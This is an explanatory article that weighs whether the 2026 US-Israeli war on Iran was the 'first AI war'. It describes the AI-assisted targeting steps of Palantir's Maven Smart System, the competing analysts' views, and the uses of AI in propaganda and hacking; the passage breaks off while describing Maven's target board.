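# Was the 2026 Iran War the First AI War?

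## The war and how strikes are chosen

The 2026 Iran war began on the morning of 28 February, when the United States and Israel launched a joint air and missile attack on Iran. The United States called its campaign Operation Epic Fury, and Israel called its own Operation Roaring Lion. American forces used artificial intelligence to help pick targets, and commentators soon called the campaign "the first AI war". Judging that label requires some knowledge of the war and more of how a modern military chooses targets.

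### The war from February to December

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials and commanders. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. It also attacked and threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which effectively closed a passage that had carried a fifth of the world's traded crude oil and natural gas.

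Pakistan helped broker a two-week ceasefire, which began on 8 April. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared a "decisive military victory" that day, though Defense One's *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran* (2026) noted that Iran could still fire on ships in the strait. The United States began a blockade of Iranian ports in mid-April and lifted it in mid-June, when the two governments reached an interim accord. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the two presidents signed a 14-paragraph memorandum on 17 June. It declared military operations over and allowed 60 days, extendable by consent, to negotiate a final nuclear deal.

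Fighting resumed before the end of the month. In July, after Iranian attacks on commercial ships, the United States carried out new waves of strikes and restored the blockade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. restores blockade on Iran after its attacks on ships* (2026). Exchanges have continued since then, but in late November ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described them as well below the level of the early fighting. On 4 December CBS News reported that the blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels, that tankers were again under attack, and that American forces had destroyed a second Iranian mine-laying sea drone within a week. There is no settlement, and Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable.

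The argument about AI mostly concerns the first phase, from 28 February to the April ceasefire, and relies on a few official figures. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing on 2 March that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. He discussed Israel's strikes separately, according to the U.S. Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gives a total of over 13,000 targets for the 38 days of major combat. Some reports attach that number to "one month", but the military's own one-month figure was 12,300, as Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* reported. The Israeli military (IDF) claims to have struck more than 4,000 targets itself in its *What Has Happened Since the Launch of Operation Roaring Lion*.

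These are the attackers' own counts. A target is an entry on a list, such as a base or a headquarters, and may take many bombs. i24NEWS's *Over 18,000 bombs and 4,000 targets hit* gives Israeli figures of about 4,000 targets and more than 10,800 separate strike points. The American breakdown is incomplete. The White House lists over 2,000 command-and-control targets, over 1,500 air defence targets, over 1,450 defence industry targets, and smaller groups of naval, drone, mine and missile targets. These total roughly 7,500, which leaves more than 5,000 targets without a published category.

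### What the word AI covers

People use "AI" in this debate for at least four different things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another. To keep them apart, suppose Iran has parked a truck-mounted air defence radar at the edge of a coastal town, and American planners want to find and destroy it.

Computer vision is machine learning that detects and labels objects in images and video. Developers train a model on many pictures in which people have marked the objects of interest. Given a new satellite photograph, the model might draw a box around a truck, label it "radar vehicle", and give a score for how well the image fits that label. The score does not indicate who owns the truck or whether it works. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence, starting with computer vision for drone video.

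Data fusion combines reports from different sensors about the same object. For example, a receiver on an aircraft gives the direction of a radar signal, a satellite gives a position, and an intercepted radio call mentions an air defence unit near a town. Fusion software works out that all three probably concern one truck and puts one symbol on the map. Much of this is geometry and statistics, and it is much older than the current excitement about AI. Data fusion is the core of the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built out of Project Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers information and recommends options to people, who formally decide.

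A large language model is an AI, trained on text, that can summarise, answer questions and draft. One example is Anthropic's Claude, which Klare says was merged with Maven in late 2024. With such a model, an officer can type a question in plain English ("which radars could see aircraft on this route?") and get a list with reasons, without searching several databases. The answer can be no more reliable than the records the model draws on, and it may read smoothly even when it is wrong.

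An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. The Pentagon's standing policy, Directive 3000.09, uses much the same definition. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a person decides to attack each target, not on how sophisticated the software is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto a radar whose signal it detects. It needs no machine learning to do this, but it is autonomous by this definition because nobody chooses the particular radar. Maven is far more advanced software, but it is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person orders each strike.

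### From a radar signal to a strike

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Its speed depends heavily on the kind of target. For a fixed site such as a command bunker, staff can do nearly all the work long before a war. Caine told reporters on 2 March that the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against its target set. Other targets appear or move during the fighting, and the military calls these dynamic. A Pentagon briefing reproduced by Iran Watch lists a new launcher, a new location or a new troop formation as examples. According to LatestLY, Caine said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, or about three in ten.

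The hypothetical radar is a dynamic target because it left its known position on the fifth day of the war and may move again in an hour or two.

The first step is detection, which happens before anyone decides anything about an attack. An American aircraft picks up radar pulses from a spot where the map shows no radar, and a satellite photographs the area. Software can compare the pulses with a library of known radar types, and computer vision can go through far more images than a room of analysts could. People decide where the aircraft and satellites search, and an analyst looks at the images the software flags.

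The next step is identification. The analyst has to establish that the truck carries a working Iranian military radar and not a decoy, exactly where it stands, and what is around it. Fusion software can overlay the signal, the photograph, the intercepted call and older records of the site. Agreement between sources is evidence only if they are independent. If the label on the map and the entry in the database both come from the same old survey, they will agree but may both be wrong. According to Klare, outdated maps are the most likely cause of the first-day strike on a school in Minab. Formally, an intelligence analyst confirms the identification and is responsible for it.

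Then someone has to propose the radar for attack, a step called target nomination. This produces a file with the radar's coordinates, a description, the reason it matters, and the effect its loss would have on Iran's defences. Much of this is clerical work that a language model can draft. Maven and Claude together could also list targets by type, including radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. The ranking depends on what the commander wants. A radar that covers tomorrow's flight route should rank above a larger one that covers empty desert, and someone has to tell the system about that route. A targeting officer submits the file, but nomination does not authorise a strike.

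The proposed strike then goes through legal and civilian-harm review. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers may aim only at military objectives, must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and may not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The radar is clearly a military objective, but there may be a clinic 150 metres away. If the clinic is in the data, software can take seconds to check the coordinates against a list of protected sites, model the blast from a given warhead, and estimate how many people are likely to be in nearby buildings at a given hour.

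The law, however, gives no formula for what counts as "excessive", so the commander makes that judgement with advice from a military lawyer. Software may also have a role. Ahmed (2026), in *Integration of AI in Iran War fuels ethical debate*, cites a magazine report that Maven can apply automated legal reasoning to the grounds for a strike. The claim is second-hand, and Ahmed's opinion article does not explain how the feature works or show that anyone relied on it in Iran.

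Staff often go back and forth between the review and the choice of weapon. A 900-kilogram bomb would certainly destroy the truck but might also bring down the clinic's wall. A smaller glide bomb would probably be enough. Software is well suited to matching weapons to targets because the inputs are known: which aircraft are in range, what they are carrying, how much fuel they have, and what each weapon does to a thin-skinned vehicle. According to Klare, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions. Planners formally choose among the options or write their own. If they change the warhead, they have to redo the estimate of civilian harm.

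Approval is the step most people mean by a human "in the loop". A commander with the authority to order the strike looks at the file, the legal advice and the proposed weapon, and says yes or no. In general, the more civilian harm the staff expect, the more senior that commander has to be. The software sends the file up to the commander and relays the order down. Stanley described commanders identifying a target and then selecting the force to attack it by clicking on a screen, in a single system that replaced "eight or nine". Formally, the decision belongs entirely to the commander, but how much the commander can examine depends on the time available. Klare writes only that officers "supposedly" review every target before the order goes out.

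During the strike, the glide bomb's guidance computer steers it to the coordinates the commander approved. The steering is automated, but the bomb does not select its target, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The pilot can still hold fire if he or she sees a bus pull up beside the truck. A ship's crew launching a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away cannot see the target and depends completely on the earlier steps.

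The last step is damage assessment. The radar has gone silent, which may mean that the bomb destroyed it, its crew switched it off, or they are moving it. Software can compare photographs from before and after the strike and watch for the signal to return. According to Klare, the combined Maven and Claude system could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. An analyst judges whether the radar is out of action, and a commander decides whether to attack it again. If the photographs show a crater and tyre tracks but no wreckage, the search for the truck starts again.

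## What "first AI war" could mean, and three answers

On 10 March 2026, The Times of London used "the first AI war" in the headline of an article about the United States and Israel testing autonomous technology in Iran. News sites and think tanks in several countries also used the phrase that month, but they did not all mean the same thing by it.

### The first-war view

On the first-war view, the Iran war was the first to qualify as an AI war. Ynet's *The first AI war*, published on an Israeli news site in the opening days of the campaign, describes Israel's operations in Gaza as "the pilot" and Iran as the first full-scale AI war in history. According to Ynet, AI had until recently served mainly to analyse data, but both militaries were now using it to plan strikes, coordinate hundreds of aircraft and decide which interceptor to fire at which incoming missile. Yet the article also describes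 the targeting software as decision support and reports the Israeli military's position that none of its AI systems makes operational decisions. If that is right, the article's claim that AI had "moved into the driver's seat" is overstated.

One of Ynet's most striking examples, a drop in the number of soldiers needed to identify targets, also seems to predate the war. Citing The Times, Ynet reports that this work took 2,000 soldiers during the invasion of Iraq and 20 in the Iran operation. Newcastle University (2026) gives the same two numbers, but takes them from a 2024 Georgetown University investigation into the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

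GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* calls Syria the first social media war and Ukraine the first drone war. It calls Iran the first AI war because "the world's strongest military embraces the technology". People use "first" loosely in such labels. Armed drones had been flying in wars for two decades when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Ukraine got the label because drones came to dominate the fighting. By that standard, Iran could be the first AI war even if a dozen earlier wars had involved AI. But AI would need to have shaped the fighting in Iran about as much as drones shaped it in Ukraine, and GZERO Media does not claim that it did.

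*The First AI War*, from the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a think tank in New Delhi, makes the fullest argument and calls the label "not purely rhetorical". It says that gathering intelligence, identifying targets, running simulations and assigning weapons typically took weeks or months, whereas the United States made almost 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of this war and over 5,500 in the first ten days. The news headline it cites for the second number refers to targets, not strikes. The comparison is unfair because the work began before 28 February. Given the long planning that Caine described, many of the first day's targets had gone through the slow process too.

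Nina Schick, a commentator on technology and geopolitics, used the phrase differently. *Nina Schick* (O'Reilly, 2026), an interview for the New Statesman, presents her idea of "industrial intelligence", that AI has become a means for states to exercise hard power. On this view, military operations, energy supply and data centres are part of a single contest, chiefly between the United States and China. The Iran war could therefore be an AI war even if no computer had suggested a target.

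### The continuity view

The continuity view is that the Iran war extended uses of AI that earlier wars had already established. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), who directs a research centre on AI at Khazar University, takes this view in *The Iran case and evolution of AI in battlefield operations*, a Daily Sabah op-ed of 16 April. She grants that "the first AI war" is a compelling phrase but rejects it as analysis. In her account, the war in Ukraine was one of the first major examples of AI used for data processing, target identification and intelligence analysis. In Gaza, AI moved beyond a supporting role and became part of the kill chain. The Iran war followed and was "more coherent, more systematic and larger in scale", so she prefers to speak of "a new threshold".

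She also cites Venezuela, where she says American forces had already used the Maven Smart System in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Her precedents are all recent, and she leaves out the start of Project Maven in 2017, which Ynet and GZERO Media both mention and which would have helped her case.

The label matters to Shkurti Özdemir because she sees these wars as laboratories, where forces that use AI in combat learn where it helps and where it makes errors, and take that experience into the next war. She concludes that the advantage goes to whoever has deployed AI most, not simply to whoever has the best software. She also expects that the more militaries use AI, the harder it will be for states to agree on limits. Her argument is plausible, but the op-ed gives little direct evidence that a lesson from one war changed what anyone did in the next. Continuity is easiest to see within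 a single military. The United States used Maven in Venezuela and then in Iran, and Israel reportedly used its own targeting systems in Gaza and then in Iran. Ukraine is a less direct precedent because neither country was a combatant there.

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) takes a similar position more cautiously. It says Iran is "not the first war to incorporate AI systems" but a sign that AI-supported targeting is becoming normal. As evidence of this spread, it notes that NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025 and that a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said AI was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. The paper also warns that it is unclear how, and how much, American forces were using Maven in Iran.

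Newcastle University's account goes back much further, to the Second World War, when getting from reconnaissance photographs to a finished target file could take weeks or months. The US military spent the following decades trying to shorten that process, an effort it called "compressing the kill chain". During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and then drove off. A launcher could be miles away by the time American radar had located it, so the Americans needed new technology to track such targets. On this account, AI is the latest technology used to speed up targeting, which the military had been trying to do for decades.

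Ynet and Shkurti Özdemir agree about most of what happened. Both say AI was used in Gaza before Iran, and both think the Iran war went further. If the Iran war crossed a threshold, it was also the first war to do so, so Ynet could accept her description with little change to its own position. She opens by objecting that AI did not enter warfare for the first time in Iran. This is true, but anyone who calls Gaza the pilot already accepts it.

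### The limited-role view

The limited-role view is that AI explains less of the campaign than the phrase "first AI war" implies. This disagreement is about what AI did, so it is harder to resolve by choosing words more carefully.

In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, three analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, object to the picture of an algorithm that takes in raw data and puts out a finished, approved target. Maven hosts many separate tools, some more automated than others. The analysts also complain that the attention to targeting has hidden the military's other uses of AI. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites over 200 uses of AI and 55 models at various stages of deployment. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that "the Pentagon is a giant office building" and mostly uses AI for things like maintenance, logistics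 and supplies.

RUSI's analysts only partly share this view, though. They also write that striking over 1,000 targets in 24 hours was "unachievable by humans alone" and that the widespread adoption of AI "seemingly" made the pace possible. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, is more cautious. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she says that the United States was using Maven in combat on a larger scale than ever before, but that the first day's thousand targets "doesn't have to be because of AI". A military with enough aircraft, missiles and prepared target files can hit many places in a day.

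Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that AI targeting systems produce targets quickly but doubts that this achieved much. In late November he told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale" with military victory (quoted in O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

His criticism is about strategy. Someone could agree with all of it and still call the Iran War the first AI war, because a new way of fighting can fail.

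### Five tests

The three views talk past each other partly because "first AI war" could imply at least five things:

- **Earliest use:** had nobody used AI in a war before?
- **Scale:** did AI handle more targets or more data than in any earlier war?
- **Coverage:** did AI contribute to every step of the kill chain, from detection to damage assessment?
- **Dependence:** could the United States and Israel have fought the campaign without AI?
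- **Delegation:** did machines make decisions that people used to make?

The continuity view is based on which war used AI first. Supporters of the first-war view mostly concede that earlier wars used it, but point to scale, as in MP-IDSA's strike numbers, and to the range of tasks AI covered, as in Ynet's long list. The limited-role view is based on whether the campaign depended on AI, which was only a convenience if planners with older software could have hit the same targets in the same time.

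People on different sides discuss whether humans are handing decisions to machines. MP-IDSA writes of "the delegation of decisions regarding military engagement and lethality to machines", and Shkurti Özdemir fears that the human is becoming a façade for the algorithm. Adm. Brad Cooper, the American commander of the campaign, denies this in a statement quoted by Chatham House, saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

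Each test needs different evidence. One documented earlier case is enough to settle the question of earliest use, while comparing scale requires counts from several wars in the same units. Dependence is harder to test because it concerns a campaign that never took place, the same one fought without AI. GZERO Media reports contractors' estimates that removing Claude from their processes would take months, which shows that staff had built their work around it, but not that they could not have done the work another way.

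Whether a war passes a test can also depend on which kind of AI is meant. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a paper dated two days before the war, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that people should avoid the word in military debates as far as possible and name the system they mean. They survey software for decision support, weapons that select their own targets, tools for jobs such as maintenance and refuelling, and office programs. Their main point is that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Clearview AI's facial recognition may misidentify people or work worse for some ethnic groups. Primer's system, which translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, has little to do with appearance, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. GAMECHANGER, which searches the Pentagon's policy documents, raises few worries of either kind.

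Wood and colleagues borrow a comparison from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who likens AI to electricity rather than railways. Historians can argue sensibly about which war was the first railway war, but it would be strange to call any war the first electric war, because the first wars to use the telegraph, the searchlight and radar would all qualify, and they were fought in different decades.

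Much of the Iran debate has this problem. A writer who says only "AI" can combine Maven's scale with a drone's autonomy and end up describing capabilities that no single system had. MP-IDSA comes close to this when it introduces Maven as decision support and concludes with machines that hold lethal authority. Narrower claims are easier to check. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* quotes The Washington Post's report that Iran was the first time anyone had used Claude in major war operations. That claim is about one product and could be true whatever happened in Gaza.

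The advice has a limit, because when an officer picks a target on a screen that combines several technologies, outsiders can rarely tell which component did what. One of the paper's own examples, MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, combines computer vision, language processing and rule-based alerts in one platform. Maven is mixed in much the same way.

### Earlier claimants

The Iran war fails the earliest-use test by decades. Wood and colleagues date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. A better-known case is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, which the US military used in 1991 to plan transport for the Gulf War. Moving an army overseas means fitting people, vehicles and cargo to ships, aircraft, ports and dates, and one late ship can upset the rest of the schedule. DART handled this with planning and scheduling methods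 from AI research. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* says that DART dealt with up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and took hours to produce plans that would otherwise have taken weeks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that DART alone had more than repaid its 30 years of investment in AI.

DART chose no targets, and its methods did not depend on learning from data. Wood and colleagues adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of AI, which includes learning from data and improving its own behaviour. Someone who considers the Iran war the first AI war could use that definition to exclude DART. The claim that the war was the earliest to use AI would still fail, because Israel made the same claim about a war in 2021.

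In May of that year Israel fought Hamas in Gaza for twelve days, in what it called Operation Guardian of the Walls. *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism* (Antebi, 2022) reports that the Israeli military attacked more than 1,500 targets and that the operation was nicknamed "the first artificial intelligence war". The Jerusalem Post used the nickname almost at once, in the headline *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*.

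It is less clear how much the military itself claimed. The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer* says that the IDF called the operation the first AI war. A senior intelligence officer, quoted by The EurAsian Times from The Jerusalem Post, made the narrower claim that AI had for the first time been "a key component and power multiplier", in a campaign that was the first of its kind "for the IDF". Either way, the IDF had an interest in looking advanced. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, written during the later Gaza war, casts doubt on whether Israel's target-generating system was as sophisticated and autonomous as reports suggested. Such doubts weaken the stronger claims about 2021, but the 2026 Iran War could count as the earliest use of AI in war only if Israel had used none in 2021.

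People had called at least two Israeli wars the first AI war before Israel attacked Iran in 2026. In July 2021, *First "AI War"* (Dunhill, 2021) applied the label to the same Gaza conflict because of a swarm of AI-guided drones, which is a different technology from software that analyses intelligence. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Klabin wrote on Ynet's site, in *AI is everywhere since October 7, from the battlefield to the cyber arena*, that the new war in Gaza had produced "what many claim to be the First AI War". In September 2025, a former senior Israeli officer used the label for the war Israel was then fighting with its enemies, according to *How the IDF Rewired the Battlefield for the First AI War* (Ahronheim, 2025).

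These objections don't rule out a narrower claim. The introduction to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie podcast (Bateman and Manson 2026), calls Iran the first full-scale AI war for the United States. Gaza doesn't contradict that claim, so whether it holds depends on what "full-scale" means.

### Data centres as targets

Some writers call the Iran War an AI war because Iran attacked the infrastructure that AI runs on. Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) reports Iranian strikes on three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. MP-IDSA also counts three, but places them all in the Emirates, where it says Amazon had six. It says only that Iranian drones "allegedly" struck them. Neither source reports how much computing capacity Amazon lost.

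Iran's hostility to the industry is better documented. Iran published a list of American companies it considered "legitimate targets" in the Gulf, including Google, Microsoft, Palantir, Nvidia and Amazon, according to Small Wars Journal. The security company Recorded Future studied Iranian wartime statements for *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* and found that the Revolutionary Guards and the joint military headquarters mentioned AI only as a target.

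Data centres had been attacked before the Gulf strikes. Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. The Gulf strikes may have been the first on a large commercial cloud provider, but neither MP-IDSA nor Small Wars Journal makes that claim.

The Markaz Review's *The AI Struggle for Middle Earth in the U.S.-Israel War on Iran* goes much further and says that Iran's strikes on radars and data centres took out two essential parts of the chain behind AI-enabled warfare. This is partly supported by RUSI, which notes that Amazon's cloud hosts Maven. But Amazon has data centres worldwide, and a customer's software doesn't have to run in the nearest one. American forces also kept striking Iran until the April ceasefire.

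Small Wars Journal makes a broader argument about supplies. Chip factories need liquid helium, Qatar produces about 38 per cent of the world's supply, and the war blocked its exports. Gas prices rose by 50 per cent, which could raise the cost of electricity for data centres. The article calls this a "meta-targeting" of AI production. These effects are real, but they do not show that Iran meant to target AI production. Iran had older and simpler reasons to hit Qatari gas plants and obstruct the strait, and the helium shortage would have followed whatever its motive. This is close to Schick's sense of an AI war, which is so wide that almost any large war in the Gulf would now qualify.

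### Propaganda and hacking

AI-generated propaganda was widespread in the 2026 war. On 1 March Iran claimed to have struck the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and a fake video showed the ship on fire with jets sliding into the sea. Recorded Future lists other fakes from the first two weeks of the war, including missile strikes on Tel Aviv, captured American special forces and a satellite image of damage to a US base in Bahrain. The analysis company Cyabra identified 47 inauthentic accounts whose AI-generated scenes of American funerals and distressed soldiers drew over 40 million views. Cyabra suggested that hundreds of these videos came from two or three prompts.

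This had already happened on a large scale in the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos had drawn over 100 million views between them, and an analyst at the company GetReal told the BBC that it was the first conflict in which generative AI had been used at scale. So in this sense, too, an earlier war had already been called the first. Some of the same accounts were active in both wars. Recorded Future describes a Hebrew-language account that posed as an Israeli missile-warning service in June 2025 and openly promoted Iran's side after 28 February 2026.

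The totals for 2026 look larger, but they are hard to compare with the BBC's number, which covers three videos. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted nearly one billion views in 50 days for Iranian diplomatic accounts as a whole, about 30 times their pre-war level of engagement.

The kind of material changed more clearly. The best-known Iranian videos of 2026 were obviously not real footage. They were cartoons with Lego-style figures of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, set to rap songs with an AI-generated voice. Explosive Media, the group that made them, said AI let it finish a two-minute video in about a day. The group claims to be independent, though a representative told the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer. The many fakes in circulation also led people to dismiss photographs of real pro-government rallies as AI-generated, including some that The New York Times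 had published.

In hacking, AI mostly made familiar methods quicker. Recorded Future reports that Iranian groups still relied on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and destructive malware, and used language models to research victims, translate messages and write code. Evidence of AI use is often indirect. Group-IB, for example, inferred that one piece of malware was partly AI-written because its debugging messages contained emojis, which human programmers rarely put there. HarfangLab concluded that AI had helped attackers quickly build a campaign against Iranian activists but could not make up for their lack of technical understanding. Recorded Future found that AI has not fundamentally changed Iran's abilities, and this finding carries some weight because the company sells protection against such threats and might be expected to exaggerate them.

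Iranian actors also used Claude. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* describes a threat report, published by Anthropic in September, that found them using the model for domestic surveillance, malware and research into targeting American naval forces. Anthropic could detect this because Claude runs on systems it monitors. It could not monitor an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers.

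Evidence that Iran used AI in its missiles is much weaker. Its commanders regularly advertised AI-guided missiles before the war, but Recorded Future found that officials stopped mentioning AI when announcing missile attacks once the fighting began. No wreckage or enemy assessment has confirmed its use. Iran did most of its military damage with massed missiles and drones, small boats and mines, largely as it had planned before people began talking about AI wars.

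## How the Maven Smart System was used against Iran

The case for calling this the first AI war is strongest on the test of coverage. By several accounts, American forces ran most of the kill chain in a major war through one platform, the Maven Smart System. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in March that people would look back on Iran as the first large-scale combat operation driven by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Palantir sells the platform, so his statement alone is weak evidence, but there is better evidence.

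Two sources explain the platform in the most detail. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on public demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents. The second is a ten-minute talk that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave on 12 March at AIPCon 9, Palantir's customer conference. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* is a transcript of the talk. The Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War* calls Stanley's demonstration the most open example of what Maven can do.

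### What people have said about Iran

Public knowledge of Maven's role in the war comes from officials' statements, demonstrations outside combat, reporters' unnamed sources, and inference. These are not equally reliable.

Officials' statements about the war are the firmest evidence, but they give little detail. In early March, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Its commander, Adm. Cooper, said in a video on 11 March that the tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and could turn processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he named no system, and he also didn't say which processes he meant.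 Searching thousands of intelligence reports for mentions of one missile base could easily go from hours to seconds. Deciding whether to bomb the base is different, because Cooper said in the same statement that people would always make that decision.

Two months later, in May, Stanley named the system, telling a conference that Operation Epic Fury had "leveraged Palantir's Maven Smart System" for strike missions across the whole battle space, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). His statement puts Maven's use in the campaign on the record, but "leveraged" is too vague to show what the system did. The word would be accurate whether Maven proposed all 13,000 targets or mostly displayed files that analysts had written years earlier.

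A Pentagon spokesperson also gave Breaking Defense usage figures. From one month to the next, use of Maven rose by 89 per cent on classified networks and 38 per cent on unclassified ones. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425 per cent and at one point reached about 20 billion. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, that would be nearly 60 million tokens per target, or the length of several hundred novels. Either the software was rereading the same files many times, or much of the traffic had nothing to do with Iranian targets, which is quite possible because every American combatant command uses Maven. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what this use of Maven produced in Iran. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, says that the Pentagon and Palantir had also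 declined in April to comment on how Maven was performing in the war.

Demonstrations are much more detailed, but they show what the software can do with prepared data. Klare relies on the March talk for much of his description of Maven "as employed in Iran", but Stanley never mentions Iran in Flecto's transcript of it. Details from the talk are therefore weak evidence of how officers used Maven during the war.

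Reporters' unnamed sources fill part of this gap. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel for *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. It reports that during the planning Maven suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, and that AI tools evaluated strikes afterwards. Manson told Tech Policy Press that Central Command had not named Maven to her, but that her separate reporting identified it and found that both computer vision and language models were in use. These sources were in a position to know, but outsiders can't check what they said, and the Post doesn't say how many targets came from Maven's suggestions.

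The rest is inference. Pigman writes that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role, given the pace of the strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure appears to be the number of targets American forces struck, wrongly attributed to Claude, and The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Repetition can also make an inference look firmer than it is. In November, The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving US Air Force officer, placed Maven at the centre of American capabilities in the war. It links to an opinion article in The Hill for this claim.

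### From data feeds to a shared map

Maven combines data that other systems collect. Central Command's version drew on 179 feeds in 2024, by Manson's count, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Besides sensor data, the feeds can include documents and, with the right authorisation, open-source material. Many sensors use their own data formats, so engineers have to make the feeds compatible before anyone can compare them. Software can then search the combined records and place them on one map.

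Even a system with many feeds can lack the relevant one. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the Minab site later known for the school strike. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. At least two intelligence databases are still not linked to that database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. An error at this stage, before anyone chooses a target, can pass through every later step.

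Object detection draws labelled boxes around objects in images and video. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises earlier Bloomberg reporting, describes yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike sites. Analysts then confirm or correct the labels. They need the help because there are far too many images to review unaided. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

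If the software wrongly flags a harmless lorry, an analyst can reject the label, but if it misses a launcher, probably nobody looks. The Arab Reform Initiative says that the accuracy of such systems can fall as low as 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, though this figure doesn't come from Iran. Even with better accuracy, a model that recognises vehicles cannot identify what people use a building for.

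Detection probably mattered most for dynamic targets, which were a minority. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. For fixed sites, Central Command already had a list that Americans had compiled over decades. Computer vision can also help with fixed sites by comparing old and new satellite photographs pixel by pixel, but Albergotti says reviewers normally request this only after noticing something odd.

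The shared map combines the detections, the database records, and the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Manson compares it to Google Earth in an interview with Mosley (2026), *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran*. She said on Bateman and Manson's podcast that the original idea was a white dot that an operator could click to get a coordinate and then target it.

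The map can be late or out of date. When American staff used Maven to support Ukraine in 2022, Manson told Mosley, they often faced delays of eight seconds because the data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times. Outdated information is harder to notice than a delay, because a symbol from a ten-year-old survey can look as reliable as one from this morning's drone flight unless the display shows its age. Maven's supporters told Manson that every piece of data is tagged so that staff can trace its source. The tags help the officer approving a strike only if he or she checks them beforehand, though they will also help anyone investigating a bad strike afterward.

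### From a click to a strike

In the March demonstration, Stanley used satellite imagery and other feeds to narrow a list of potential targets to one car in a parking lot, according to Awesome Capital (2026), which reposted a Business Insider article. He then nominated a target with a "Left click, right click, left click". The detection became a card on a target board with columns for deliberate targets, dynamic targets, strikes in execution and completed strikes. He said each column involves a different decision-making process.

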